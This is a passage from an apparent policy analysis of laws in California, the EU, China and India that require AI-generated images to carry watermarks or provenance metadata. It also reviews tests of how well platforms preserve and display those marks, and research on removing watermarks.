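SB 1000 also requires that the mark be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", but it sets no test for this. The Act lists common edits, including cropping, resizing and converting a file to another format, in order to exempt AI tools that make only such "minor" changes to a picture from having to mark it. The list does not specify which edits a mark must survive.

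### From a contract clause to a notice procedure

Providers no longer have to make licensees promise to maintain the marking capability. Instead, when a provider grants a licence, it must notify the licensee of its obligations under the Act. According to the committee's analysis, legislators wanted rules compatible with common licensing practices.

If the provider later knows that an "identifiable" licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies with the Act, the provider has 72 hours to either end the licensee's authorisation to use the system or notify the licensee of the violation. Any notice must also warn the licensee that the provider must report an unresolved case to the state. A licensee that receives this notice must make the system compliant or stop using it and offering it to others. It has 96 hours to tell the provider which of these it did. If the licensee doesn't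 reply, or replies that it did neither, the provider must report it to California's Attorney General.

This process no longer starts with the loss of a capability. A licensed system might be able to add a watermark and still break the Act because the watermark is off. The provider could ignore this under the 2024 rules, but must now act if it knows, provided that switching off a setting counts as having "modified" the system. The Act doesn't settle that point, but the new wording is much closer to a result duty than the old.

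It is not entirely clear which obligations a provider must explain to its licensee. The only duty the Act expressly gives licensees is to respond to a notice of violation. But a licensee may itself be a covered provider. If it substantially modifies an image generator and offers the result to the public, it has arguably "produced" a generative AI system. Because the user threshold is gone, it would then have to mark its content from the first day, whether or not it received a notice. A licensee that runs an unmodified copy has a stronger argument that it did not produce a system.

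Both versions depend on what the provider knows. SB 1000 adds that providers need not "monitor, investigate, or otherwise inquire into" what licensees do with their systems. A provider can therefore make no checks without violating the Act, and it would then learn of a disabled watermark only if somebody told it or it came across the evidence by chance.

### A disabled watermark under the old and new rules

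Suppose a greeting-card company licenses an image generator and runs it on its own servers. One of the company's engineers deletes the code that adds the latent mark. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the generator's developer receives emailed proof of this from a former employee of the card company. Both versions of the Act count time in hours, including weekends.

| Time | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
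| Monday, 9 a.m. | The developer's 96 hours begin | The developer's 72 hours begin |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | No deadline | Developer must have ended the authorisation or sent a notice |
| Friday, 9 a.m. | Developer must have revoked the licence, and the card company must then stop using the system | No deadline, if the notice arrived on Thursday at 9 a.m. |
| The next Monday, 9 a.m. | No deadline | Card company must have restored the mark or stopped, and reported which |
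| After that | The state can ask a court to stop a card company that carries on | Developer must report a card company that did not comply |

The new rules make the developer act a day sooner but can leave the unmarked generator running for longer. Under the old rules, the card company would have lost its licence by Friday morning, 96 hours after the developer learned of the problem. Under the new ones, a developer that waits until Thursday to send the notice gives the card company until the following Monday, 168 hours after the developer learned of the problem. The new rules also give the card company a chance to fix its mistake and keep its licence.

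The developer owes $5,000 for each day past its deadline that it fails to act. If it acts exactly two weeks after receiving the email, it is ten days late under the old rules and owes $50,000, or eleven days late under the new rules and owes $55,000. A court that counts part of a day as a whole one might add $5,000 to either figure. The state can also recover its legal costs if it wins.

The card company faces less pressure. If it ignores the notice, it is liable for $5,000, but the daily rule mentions neither licensees nor hosts, so $5,000 may be all it owes unless it is also a covered provider. SB 1000 also deleted a provision that expressly allowed the state to seek a court order against a licensee that kept using a system after losing its licence.

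The developer may have a reason to end the card company's authorisation rather than send a notice. The duty to report to the Attorney General follows from the notice procedure, so a developer that ends the authorisation without using that procedure appears to have nothing to report. The Act also no longer expressly requires a licensee in this position to stop using the system. The developer could still sue for breach of the licence, but the card company has its own copy and might keep using it without the state knowing.

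If the card company does receive a notice, it could also falsely reply within 96 hours that it has restored the mark. The developer has no duty to check, and after such a reply it has nothing to report. It would have to act again only if it learned that the reply was false.

### An anonymous downloader

Now suppose the developer has published the generator's weights and code online. Someone known only by a username downloads them, deletes the code that adds the mark, and makes pictures on a home computer. The developer later learns of this from a forum post.

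Most open-weight models come with licence terms, so the downloader is probably a licensee. Under the old rules in SB 942, the developer would have had to revoke the licence by Friday morning, even if it could not identify the downloader. The developer could have announced the revocation publicly, but that would not have affected the copy on the downloader's computer. Revocation might not even have been legally possible. For example, the Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b, grants its copyright permission irrevocably.

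Under the new rules, the developer probably does not have to do anything. A username alone is unlikely to make someone "identifiable", so the 72-hour period never begins and the developer has no one to notify or report. SB 1000 removed a duty that developers of open-weight models could hardly have met, but it did not give them another way to deal with anonymous changes.

The law reaches further if the downloader uploads the altered generator for others to use. That person has then arguably produced a publicly accessible AI system and must mark its output or face a penalty of $5,000 a day. The old rules would have applied only once the altered version had more than a million monthly users. The state would still have to identify the person, and it may have little power over someone abroad. From January 2027, it can also pursue the operator of the site that hosts the altered version, who is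 easier to identify and locate. The operator must stop offering the generator once they know that it does not mark its output.

If the downloader keeps the altered generator at home and posts only the pictures, neither version of the Act covers the removal of the mark. The downloader does not offer a system to the public, so has no duty to mark anything. The original host offered a version that did apply the mark. The developer cannot enforce a revocation under the old rules and does not have to try under the new ones. A social platform that receives the pictures must preserve and display their provenance data, but these pictures never had any.

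## The European Union, China and India: duties to ensure that AI content is marked

Until September 2026, California required licensees to keep their image generators able to mark their output. The European Union, China and India instead impose a result duty by requiring someone to ensure that AI-generated content is marked. They differ on who is responsible and on what a platform must do when it receives an unmarked picture.

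### Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) applies to providers of AI systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text. They "shall ensure that the outputs of the AI system are marked" in a way that software can read, and that the outputs are detectable as artificial. California's Act, by contrast, does not cover text.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat marking and detection as separate duties, so a provider that watermarks every picture but gives nobody a way to detect the watermark has not complied. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the regulators who enforce Article 50 will probably use them as a starting point.

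The article's feasibility clause covers only the quality of the marking. The provider's technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. On a literal reading, a provider can defend fragile marks by arguing that nothing better was feasible, but it cannot use the clause to justify adding no marks at all.

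The Commission reads the article a little more leniently. It accepts that some business software need not mark its output if the output is strictly technical, only a limited group of professionals sees it, and safeguards keep it inside the company. A video game that generates scenes and never stores them may also leave them unmarked if marking is not feasible and players know that AI is involved. Neither exemption appears in Article 50(2). A court might accept them as proportionate, or might decide that the legislature would have included them if it had wanted them.

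The Commission interprets "technically feasible" more strictly. It judges feasibility objectively, by what available technology can do, so a start-up cannot use a shortage of engineers as an excuse. Providers need not adopt methods that are still experimental, but they must update their marks as accepted practice improves. This resembles the Seabed Disputes Chamber's view that diligence becomes more demanding as knowledge advances.

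The Act exempts systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied, as well as certain systems that the law authorises for fighting crime. According to the Commission's examples, software can correct grammar, translate a text or remove red-eye from a photograph without adding a mark. It must add one if it summarises the text or removes a person from the photograph in a way that changes the photograph's meaning. The Commission also says the duty does not cover computer code.

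Article 50(2) does not specify whether a mark must still be there when someone sees the picture. Providers must comply from the time they put a system on the market, for as long as it is used in the form they supplied. The robustness requirement extends the duty somewhat, because the Commission defines robustness as continuing to work after common alterations and deliberate attacks. When a platform's compression removes the mark from a picture, the provider is in breach only if a feasible method would have produced a mark that survived.

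Viewers cannot see a machine-readable mark, so Article 50(4) also requires deployers, including individuals who use AI professionally, to disclose that a deep fake is artificial. They must also disclose when text that informs the public on matters of public interest is AI-written, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This is also a result duty, although the Act allows a less obtrusive notice for deep fakes in evidently artistic or satirical works.

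Private individuals have no duty to label deep fakes. In the Commission's example of a personal Christmas card with deep fakes on it, the provider of the image generator must put a machine-readable mark in the pictures, but the sender need not disclose that AI made them. The exemption also covers people who post deep fakes on social media in a purely personal capacity. For such posts, the machine-readable mark may be the only evidence of where the picture came from.

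### Why the maker of a bare model has no duty to mark

Article 50(2) binds the provider of an AI *system*. A model is one component of a system, and the public can use it only when someone adds other parts, such as an interface. A company that publishes only the weights of an image model has therefore not provided a system. The European Commission confirms that Article 50 does not cover providers of free and open-source components, including models. It encourages them to build in marking where this is feasible and proportionate, and suggests that marking may be one of the measures that developers of the most capable general-purpose models take against systemic risks.

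The AI Act exempts many open-source systems, but not those covered by Article 50. A free, open-source image generator must therefore mark its pictures, just as ChatGPT must.

If the company that designs party invitations builds its app on a downloaded image model, it becomes the provider of an AI system and has to add the marks itself when the model has no watermark. If the model's developer has built one in, the company can rely on it but still has to demonstrate that the watermark meets the Act's standard. The duty thus falls on the business closest to the customer, which may know the least about watermarking.

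A model can be hard to distinguish from a system because developers often publish weights together with code that runs the model, and sometimes with a simple interface. The Commission exempts a component only if it does not itself constitute a system, "in part or in whole", so a package that works as soon as someone installs it may fall within Article 50.

Someone who downloads a bare model and runs it on a home computer may be the only person who has assembled a system, which arguably makes them a provider. The exemption for personal use covers only the duties of deployers, so this person would have a legal duty to watermark their own pictures. A regulator seems unlikely to enforce that duty.

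### Dates, penalties and enforcement

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU's July amendments gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking and detection duty. The amendments did not delay the duty to label deep fakes. Nobody has to mark content generated before August.

A provider or deployer that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. National market surveillance authorities enforce the article. The Commission's AI Office does so for providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Anyone who believes a company has broken the rules can complain.

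Enforcement of the marking duty has had almost no time to develop. For any generator that was on sale before August, the duty took effect only days ago.

### Three versions of the Code of Practice

Because Article 50(2) does not specify which marks are sufficient, the AI Act provides for a voluntary code of practice. Six independent experts led the drafting and published three versions. The *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) set out their initial proposals in December. The *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) followed in March, and the final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) in June.

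The final version defines what signatories "will" do as required and what they are "encouraged" to do as voluntary. Between December and June, the experts replaced "will" with "encouraged" in several places that matter for open-weight models.

| | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks built into open weights | Signatories "will implement" them during training | No specific measure | No specific measure |
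| Marking at the level of the model | Signatories "will implement" it before release | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Function for adding visible labels | Signatories will provide it, switched on by default | Encouraged, for use at the user's discretion | Encouraged, for use at the user's discretion |
| Ban on removing marks | Signatories will include one in their terms or documentation | Same, for intentional removal; with an open licence, alerting users is enough | Same, but only for metadata; with an open licence, alerting users is enough |

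The December measure on open weights concerned what the experts called structural marking, in which a developer would train the model to produce watermarked output without a separate program. A user could then no longer avoid the watermark by deleting a few lines of code. The measure was meant to help companies that build products on open-weight models comply with the Act.

Bontcheva and colleagues recognised a weakness in this approach. A watermark depends on a secret key, which determines the pattern the detector looks for. If the watermark is part of an open-weight model, the key is in effect part of the download. The first draft's glossary therefore describes the security of such marks as "inherently limited". Someone with enough skill might recover the key and use it to erase the watermark or forge it on a real photograph.

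According to Bontcheva and colleagues, the experts softened the draft by making elements that went beyond the AI Act's obligations voluntary. This explains the change to model-level marking, since Article 50(2) does not bind the makers of models. It also explains the change to visible labels, since Article 50(4) makes these the deployer's job and a default duty on providers would have gone further than the Act.

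The Code no longer contains the measure on open weights, even as a voluntary one, though it still encourages developers of open-weight models, among others, to add watermarks at model level. A code meant to help companies prove that they obey a law is poorly suited to creating duties for companies the law doesn't cover. If the EU wants marks in open weights, it will probably have to amend the Act.

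The removal ban changed more gradually. The December draft required signatories to prohibit removing or tampering with the marks. This was awkward for open-source developers, whose licences typically let people modify the software freely. Since March, developers using such licences have only had to alert users to the ban in their documentation. The warning referred to a "requirement" in March and to a "best practice" by June.

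The June version also narrowed what signatories must forbid. The two drafts covered marks in general, but the final ban covers only metadata, so a signatory's terms need not forbid users from removing a watermark. To compensate, the experts added a promise that signatories will not sell or promote tools designed to circumvent machine-readable marks of any kind.

A duty to include a ban in one's terms resembles the contract clause in California's 2024 law. The signatory complies by writing the ban, whether or not users obey it, and the Code acknowledges that nobody can guarantee compliance further down the chain. When a user uploads a marked file for editing, the signatory's system must also keep the existing metadata as far as feasible, provided an open standard makes it recognisable.

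The law firm Slaughter and May thinks the Code offers limited comfort in the case that worries people most, in which someone strips a robust mark from a deep fake and spreads the unmarked version widely. The provider may have complied fully with the Code, but viewers would still have no mark to detect.

### What signatories have to do

The final Code normally requires images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs to carry both an imperceptible watermark and digitally signed metadata that records whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The experts reason that no single technique yet satisfies all of the Act's requirements, and that these two have different weaknesses. Signatories can use a single technique in future if they prove that it works at least as well.

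Plain text has nowhere to store metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Signatories must watermark any passage of more than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), although Bontcheva and colleagues accept that the watermark may be less reliable in a short passage than in a long one. A single layer of marking is also enough for a product such as a car's navigation system, if its output cannot leave the device.

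The Code normally requires signatories to keep the key that signs the metadata confidential, but it allows an exception where the setting makes this impossible, as it may when a generator runs on the user's own machine. A signature made with an exposed key is weaker evidence, because someone else could have used the key.

Each signatory must also supply a free detector for every type of mark it uses. The detector must be available to the general public if they may see the content. Signatories may restrict detectors for plain text to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because the results could mislead non-experts. Signatories with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. A company that closes down must hand its detector to the authorities so that they can check its old content.

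A viewer who wants to check a picture may currently have to guess which company's detector to try. Signatories therefore have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable. They can give outside software a standard way to query the detectors, embed a public pointer to the right detector in the content, build a shared detector, or use another method that works comparably well. Google's portal, which already reads marks from several companies, is a step in this direction.

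The Code lists what marks should withstand, including compression, screenshots, cropping, translation, and printing followed by scanning. Signatories must also test marks against deliberate attacks. They are responsible for the metadata and watermark together, so it does not matter if a screenshot removes the metadata as long as the watermark is still readable.

Signatories to the Code must demonstrate "low" error rates, but the experts did not specify how low, and until recognised benchmarks exist, each company may test against its own. California also sets no threshold for its requirement that a mark be "extraordinarily difficult to remove". A regulator can still learn more under the European arrangement, because companies must document their tests and show them on request.

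### Who signed

The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories on 18 November, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes widely used open-weight image models. The list does not include xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI or Alibaba.

These four companies must still obey Article 50 wherever it applies to them, but they forgo an easier way to prove that they do. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate, so regulators will mainly check whether signatories do what it requires. Companies that do not sign must show that their own measures are adequate. The Commission expects them to compare those measures with the Code's and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

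Developers of bare models can also sign the Code. Its commitments then apply to the model "as appropriate", so it is unclear how much a developer of open weights promises by signing. The Code still only encourages watermarking at model level, and a developer would presumably rely on that wording.

### China: visible labels, with a way to opt out

China has required labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025, under the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies. The Measures distinguish explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are in the file's data. A mandatory national standard sets the details. For example, the height of the text in a picture's label must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shorter side.

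The Measures build on rules for "deep synthesis" from 2023. Together, they create almost every form of duty:

| Who | What they must do | Form of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Services whose output could mislead the public, such as face-swapping apps | Put a visible or audible label on the content, including on files that users download | Result duty that a user can ask to have lifted |
| Other generation services | Provide a labelling function and tell users about it | Duty to offer an option |
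| Generation services | Put an implicit label in the file's metadata | Result duty |
| Platforms | Check posts for signs of AI generation and add a notice | Result duty |
| Users | Declare AI-generated content when they post it | Result duty |
| Everyone | Not maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide labels, or help others to do so | Preservation duty |

China requires a hidden label in the file's metadata, the kind of mark most easily lost, and only encourages watermarks. The EU's Code normally calls for both metadata and watermarks.

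Under Article 9 of the Measures, a user can ask a service for content without the explicit label. The service may agree if its user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling, and if it keeps records, including of who received the content, for at least six months. The explicit label therefore works much like a default duty, since it is present unless a user asks for its removal. The implicit label is still required, so an advertising agency can obtain a picture with no explicit label, but the metadata will still identify it as AI-generated.

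Platforms must check more than metadata. If the metadata identifies a post as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers so. If there is no such metadata but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform must say that it may be AI-generated. If the user declares nothing but the platform detects a label or other traces of generation, it must mark the post as suspected AI content. In each case it must also add its own record to the file's metadata. A large platform in California will have to show only what surviving provenance data indicates, so it will have no duty to label a picture that carries none.

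China's ban on removing labels is also broader than the others, because it applies to everyone. In the EU, a user who strips a mark may break a company's terms of service but does not break Article 50(2). The main limit on the Chinese ban is that it covers only those who remove labels "maliciously". A platform whose software discards metadata whenever it compresses a file would have a good defence, unless someone showed that it had chosen the software because it discards metadata.

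The Measures bind companies that provide online services. A developer that only publishes model weights does not generate content for users, so the labelling duties appear not to apply to it. DeepSeek, for example, has to label what its chatbot app produces, but the rules do not clearly require it to build marks into the weights it publishes.

The Measures set no fines of their own and refer to penalties in other laws. App stores must ask whether an app generates content and check its labelling before listing it, and companies must supply information about labelling when they register their algorithms with the state. China's Cyberspace Administration also runs campaigns against unlabelled content, and in February 2026 it announced that it had penalised thousands of accounts. Most such cases concern people who post content, which suggests that the duty to declare is easier to enforce than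 the duty to embed good metadata.

### India: labels as a condition of legal protection

India's government amended its rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. They cover audio and visual content that a computer has created or altered and that portrays a person or event in a way people are likely to mistake for the real thing. A convincing fake photograph of a politician would be covered, but a cartoon on a party invitation would not. The changes also do not cover text on its own or routine editing in good faith.

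An intermediary that offers a tool for making such content must label the content prominently. It must also embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, with a unique identifier, to the extent technically feasible. Both are result duties, but only the second is limited by technical feasibility. A draft from October 2025 would have required visible labels to cover at least 10% of the picture. The government dropped this figure from the final rules, so regulators and courts will have to interpret "prominently".

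The intermediary must not enable anyone to modify, suppress or remove the label or the metadata. This duty falls on the intermediary, not the user. It seems to rule out an export button for unmarked copies, so India has no equivalent of China's Article 9. A user who crops out the label with other software has not obviously broken these rules, although how they use the picture may break other laws.

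The toolmaker must also take reasonable and appropriate technical measures to stop users from creating unlawful content, such as child sexual abuse material, intimate images of people who did not consent, or forged documents. This duty requires effort rather than success, much like the EU's new rule on sexual images.

Social media companies with more than five million registered users in India must also ask users whether a post is synthetic before it appears, use technical measures to verify the answer, and label the post if it is synthetic. A company that knowingly permits unlabelled synthetic content, or fails to act on it, counts as having failed in its due diligence.

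Indian law normally protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post if they exercise due diligence. Under an unusual sanction, a company that breaks the labelling rules can lose this protection and may then have to answer in court for the content itself. The government made the same threat in January 2026, before the new rules existed, when it demanded that X deal with sexualised images made by its chatbot Grok. Because the outcome depends on later lawsuits or prosecutions, a company cannot easily predict the consequences of leaving a picture unlabelled.

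India's rules fit open-weight models badly. In Indian law, an intermediary is roughly someone who handles electronic records for others or provides a service connected with those records. A website that generates pictures on request may fit this description, though this is debatable. A developer that publishes weights and never sees what people make with them fits it much less well.

### A fake photograph from a downloaded model

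Suppose someone downloads a bare image model with no built-in watermark, runs it at home, and makes a realistic picture of a mayor accepting a bribe. They then post it on a large social network as a real photograph. The model's developer probably hasn't broken any marking duty in the EU, China or India.

In the EU, the person who made the picture does not have to label it if they acted in a purely personal capacity, but a political consultancy would. The AI Act places no duty on the social network. The European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people identify AI content, but this picture never had a mark. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. That duty concerns their service as a whole, so one missed picture would hardly prove a breach.

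In China, the person has broken the rules by failing to declare that the picture is AI-generated, and the platform must flag the picture if it detects traces of AI. In India, the platform must ask whether the picture is synthetic and then check the answer. Both countries therefore give the platform a backup duty for content that was never marked, and a platform is easier to find than an anonymous user.

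How well the labelling duty works depends on whether a platform can recognise an unmarked AI-generated picture. When Bontcheva and colleagues completed the European Code in June 2026, they judged this kind of forensic detection too immature to meet the AI Act's quality requirements and made it optional. A Chinese or Indian platform has to attempt it anyway. If its detector flags too few pictures, a fake photograph of a mayor goes through without a notice, and if it flags too many, it will label real photographs as suspected fakes.

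## How well provenance marks survive editing, uploading and sharing

A platform has an easier task when an AI-generated picture arrives with a mark, because it only has to read the mark and tell viewers what it found. Journalists and academics tested large platforms on this several times between October 2025 and September 2026. The platforms got better at labelling AI content over that year, but most still delete provenance metadata from the copies they distribute.

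### How signed metadata works

A provenance record under the C2PA standard has three parts (C2PA, 2025). Assertions are statements about the file, such as how someone made it. The claim gathers the assertions into one structure, and the signature shows who vouches for them. C2PA calls the whole record a manifest or Content Credential.

Suppose OpenAI's software has just drawn a party invitation. It then builds the record in roughly four steps:

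1. It writes an assertion about what happened. For an AI-generated picture, this gives the action as "created" and the source as a trained algorithm.
2. It computes a hash of the file, leaving out the space that will hold the record, and saves the hash in another assertion. C2PA calls this the hard binding.
3. It lists the assertions in the claim and signs the claim with OpenAI's secret key.
4. It inserts the record into the file, along with a certificate that links the key to OpenAI.

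To check a signed provenance record, a viewer's software recomputes the hash, verifies the signature, and confirms that the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted authorities.

Passing these checks shows who signed the record and that it is intact, but C2PA stresses that it does not show that the record is true. For example, a camera could produce a valid record for a photograph of a computer screen showing an AI-generated picture.

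If the customer crops the invitation in software that supports the standard, the software writes a new record with a new hash. It keeps the earlier record and lists the original picture as an "ingredient" in the new one, so a viewer can trace the picture's history.

### Why ordinary handling breaks the record

When someone uploads a picture, a social platform usually makes new versions of it, such as a smaller one for phones. These look the same as the original but contain different data, so they don't match the hash in the original provenance record. If the platform copied that record into the new files, the check would fail. To keep the provenance valid, the platform has to write and sign a new record for each version. A ban on stripping provenance data may therefore require a platform to build new software rather than just leave the data alone.

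A screenshot loses the record because the phone or computer creates a new file from what is on the screen.

Users can also lose the record when they save a file. A reporter for The Decoder, a technology news site, tried two ways of saving a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Sora's download button kept the record, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it. A user who did this would have no reason to suspect that the record was missing.

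### How a watermark or fingerprint can recover a record

A watermark used to recover a lost record holds only a short identifier and an indication of where the record is stored, according to *Durable Content Credentials*, an explainer from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the C2PA standard. The company that makes the picture stores a copy of the record in an online repository, where software can look it up with the identifier.

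A fingerprint lookup works without anything embedded in the picture. Software computes a short description of the content, called a fingerprint, and searches a repository for a similar one. Resizing a picture barely changes its fingerprint, whereas even a slight change to a file completely changes its hash. Because the match is approximate, C2PA's guidance for developers recommends that a person compare the two pictures.

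Fingerprints also help against forged watermarks. Suppose a politician's supporters copy the watermark from an AI-generated picture onto a real photograph so that people will dismiss the photograph as fake. If the signed record that the watermark leads to includes a fingerprint of the AI-generated picture, software can detect that the photograph doesn't match it.

Recovery works only if someone stored the record beforehand and the repository is still running. C2PA does not operate a central repository, and in 2025 its members were still discussing how software should find the right repository. The viewer also has to think to check, which most people scrolling through a feed will not do.

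### Three ways a mark can fail to inform viewers

| What goes wrong | Example | Duty that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Someone strips the mark while processing the file | A platform compresses an upload and loses the metadata | A preservation duty on the platform, or a duty on the developer to use a mark that survives common edits |
| The platform receives the mark but does not show viewers a label | A platform reads the metadata only for its own purposes | A result duty on the platform to display what the mark indicates |
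| Someone removes the mark on purpose | A fraudster cleans a fake photograph before posting it | A preservation duty on users, or a duty on the developer to make removal hard |

A platform can read a picture's provenance metadata, label the picture as AI-made and then delete the metadata. Its own viewers will see the label, but someone who downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere will pass on an unmarked file.

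Deliberate removal is the hardest of these problems for a law to address, because people who remove marks to deceive others also tend to hide who they are. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) criticises C2PA metadata for assuming a fairly stable environment and non-adversarial parties.

### What happened when testers uploaded AI content

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a C2PA record, and posted it to eight platforms using the default settings. All eight deleted the record. Only YouTube showed a notice, which viewers had to open the video's description to see. It read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

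A larger test published the same month, with 516 posts instead of one video, also found that most AI content went unlabelled. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, or 33%. Pinterest did best at labelling images, with 55%, while TikTok labelled only content from its own AI tool. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

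Indicator ran a second test in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than in October.

In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested ten popular AI tools for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). They made 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, uploaded them to four platforms, and checked for labels after 24 hours. They uploaded only the eight videos to YouTube.

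| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 (Indicator) | Share labelled, September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads in September, or 61%, although 15 of the 17 files had a machine-readable mark. The two tests used different AI tools, and the September test was small, so minor differences between their results mean little. Instagram probably did improve, because it labelled all the files from Google and OpenAI in September.

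The platforms' results were also inconsistent. YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI in March but missed the one OpenAI video in September. TikTok labelled content from Google and Meta in September but missed both files from OpenAI.

### Marks that platforms fail to recognise

A platform can check for provenance marks and still miss one that a generator added. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, used Indicator's March results to work out why. Meta's image generator recorded the use of AI in an ordinary photo metadata field. Google and OpenAI put the same information inside a C2PA record but used different versions of the C2PA standard.

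LinkedIn appeared to check only for C2PA records, so it missed Meta's pictures. Instagram appeared to check only the ordinary metadata. Pinterest checked both but could not interpret Google's more complex records. IPTC recommends that AI companies put the information in both C2PA records and ordinary metadata, which would be an easy improvement. A law that requires generators to mark content and platforms to display the marks will work poorly unless both use compatible formats.

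Some platforms have since promised to do more. TikTok took a seat on C2PA's steering committee in July, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Membership alone is weak evidence of good practice, because Google, Meta and Microsoft already had seats when The Washington Post found that their platforms deleted C2PA records. In *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, Hutchinson (2026) reported in November that X was testing an automated way to detect and label AI-generated posts.

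A viewer who sees no label can try a detector, but in August 2026 many companies' detectors were also missing or unreliable. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies that California's and the EU's new rules appeared to cover. Seven had no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that correctly identified all the test images from its own generator.

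### What was left in the files after upload

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts to see which marks remained. Most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could read. These tools look for SynthID watermarks, so the platforms' processing probably removed the metadata but not the watermarks.

TikTok consistently added its own C2PA record to the files it labelled, and YouTube did so for some, so a large platform can attach provenance data to the versions it creates. But most platforms had made little progress on preserving metadata since The Washington Post's test. From January 2027, California will forbid large platforms from knowingly stripping it.

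### Labels on deepfakes that people actually posted

Test uploads show what platforms do with unaltered files, but people who post deepfakes may have removed the marks first. So Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts and examined a random sample of 500 by hand. They found 43 deepfakes among the 400 sampled posts that came from searches on topics such as war, floods and Donald Trump. Only 14 of these (33%) had a platform's AI label, added by either the platform or the person posting.

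Posts found through AI-related search terms, such as "madewithai", had labels more often. People who openly describe their content as AI-generated may be more willing to label it and less likely to remove its marks. If so, labels are least common on posts that don't disclose their use of AI, where viewers need them most. The researchers also classified a post as AI-generated only if it had clear visual signs, so they may have missed the most convincing deepfakes.

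### How well watermarks withstand editing

Watermarks survive compression better than metadata does, but heavier editing can destroy them. Reuters tested Meta's watermark, Content Seal, in July 2026. According to its report, carried by GDN Online, Meta's detector recognised all 40 original images the reporters had generated. After they cropped the images to between a third and a half of their original size, the detector missed 22 of them (55%). Meta replied that the detector was a preview and that heavy cropping can remove the signal.

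Cropping this heavily is not unusual, since someone might do it to cut one person out of a group photograph. Siwei Lyu, a researcher whom Reuters interviewed, had not tested Meta's tool, but he explained in the University at Buffalo's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped* (2026) that how much an edit damages a watermark depends on the watermark's design.

EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, reported that Google's detector failed to recognise a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated image, and that people have created tools they claim can remove Google's watermarks. Visible marks are easier to remove. According to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025), tutorials on removing the Sora logo appeared on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok within a week of the app's release.

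Senator Becker, who wrote California's marking law, acknowledged that some methods cannot yet withstand file compression, added noise or conversion to another format. His statement appears in a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). The feasibility clause in California's durability requirement may therefore excuse many such failures.

### The argument that no watermark can be guaranteed

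Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that better engineering cannot fully solve this problem. They call a watermark "strong" if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without significantly reducing the quality of the content. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions, which in simplified form are:

1. The attacker can tell whether a changed version is still good enough.
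2. The attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and enough of these changes can lead to a wide range of other good versions.
3. The detector rarely reports a watermark in content that doesn't have one.

The attacker repeatedly makes small changes and rejects any that reduce quality too much. Eventually, the result is close to a random choice from all the good versions and is no longer connected to the original watermark. The detector rarely flags unmarked content, so it will probably not flag this version either. The attacker does not need the secret key, or even to know which watermarking method the developer used.

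Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on existing watermarks for text and images. It removed them with only a minor loss of quality.

The assumption that an attacker can judge quality is fairly safe for a party invitation, since anyone can see whether it still looks good. It is less safe for a long technical document, where a small change could introduce an error the attacker doesn't notice. But Zhang and colleagues expected their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI models improved. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and an attacker can now ask a capable one to judge the quality.

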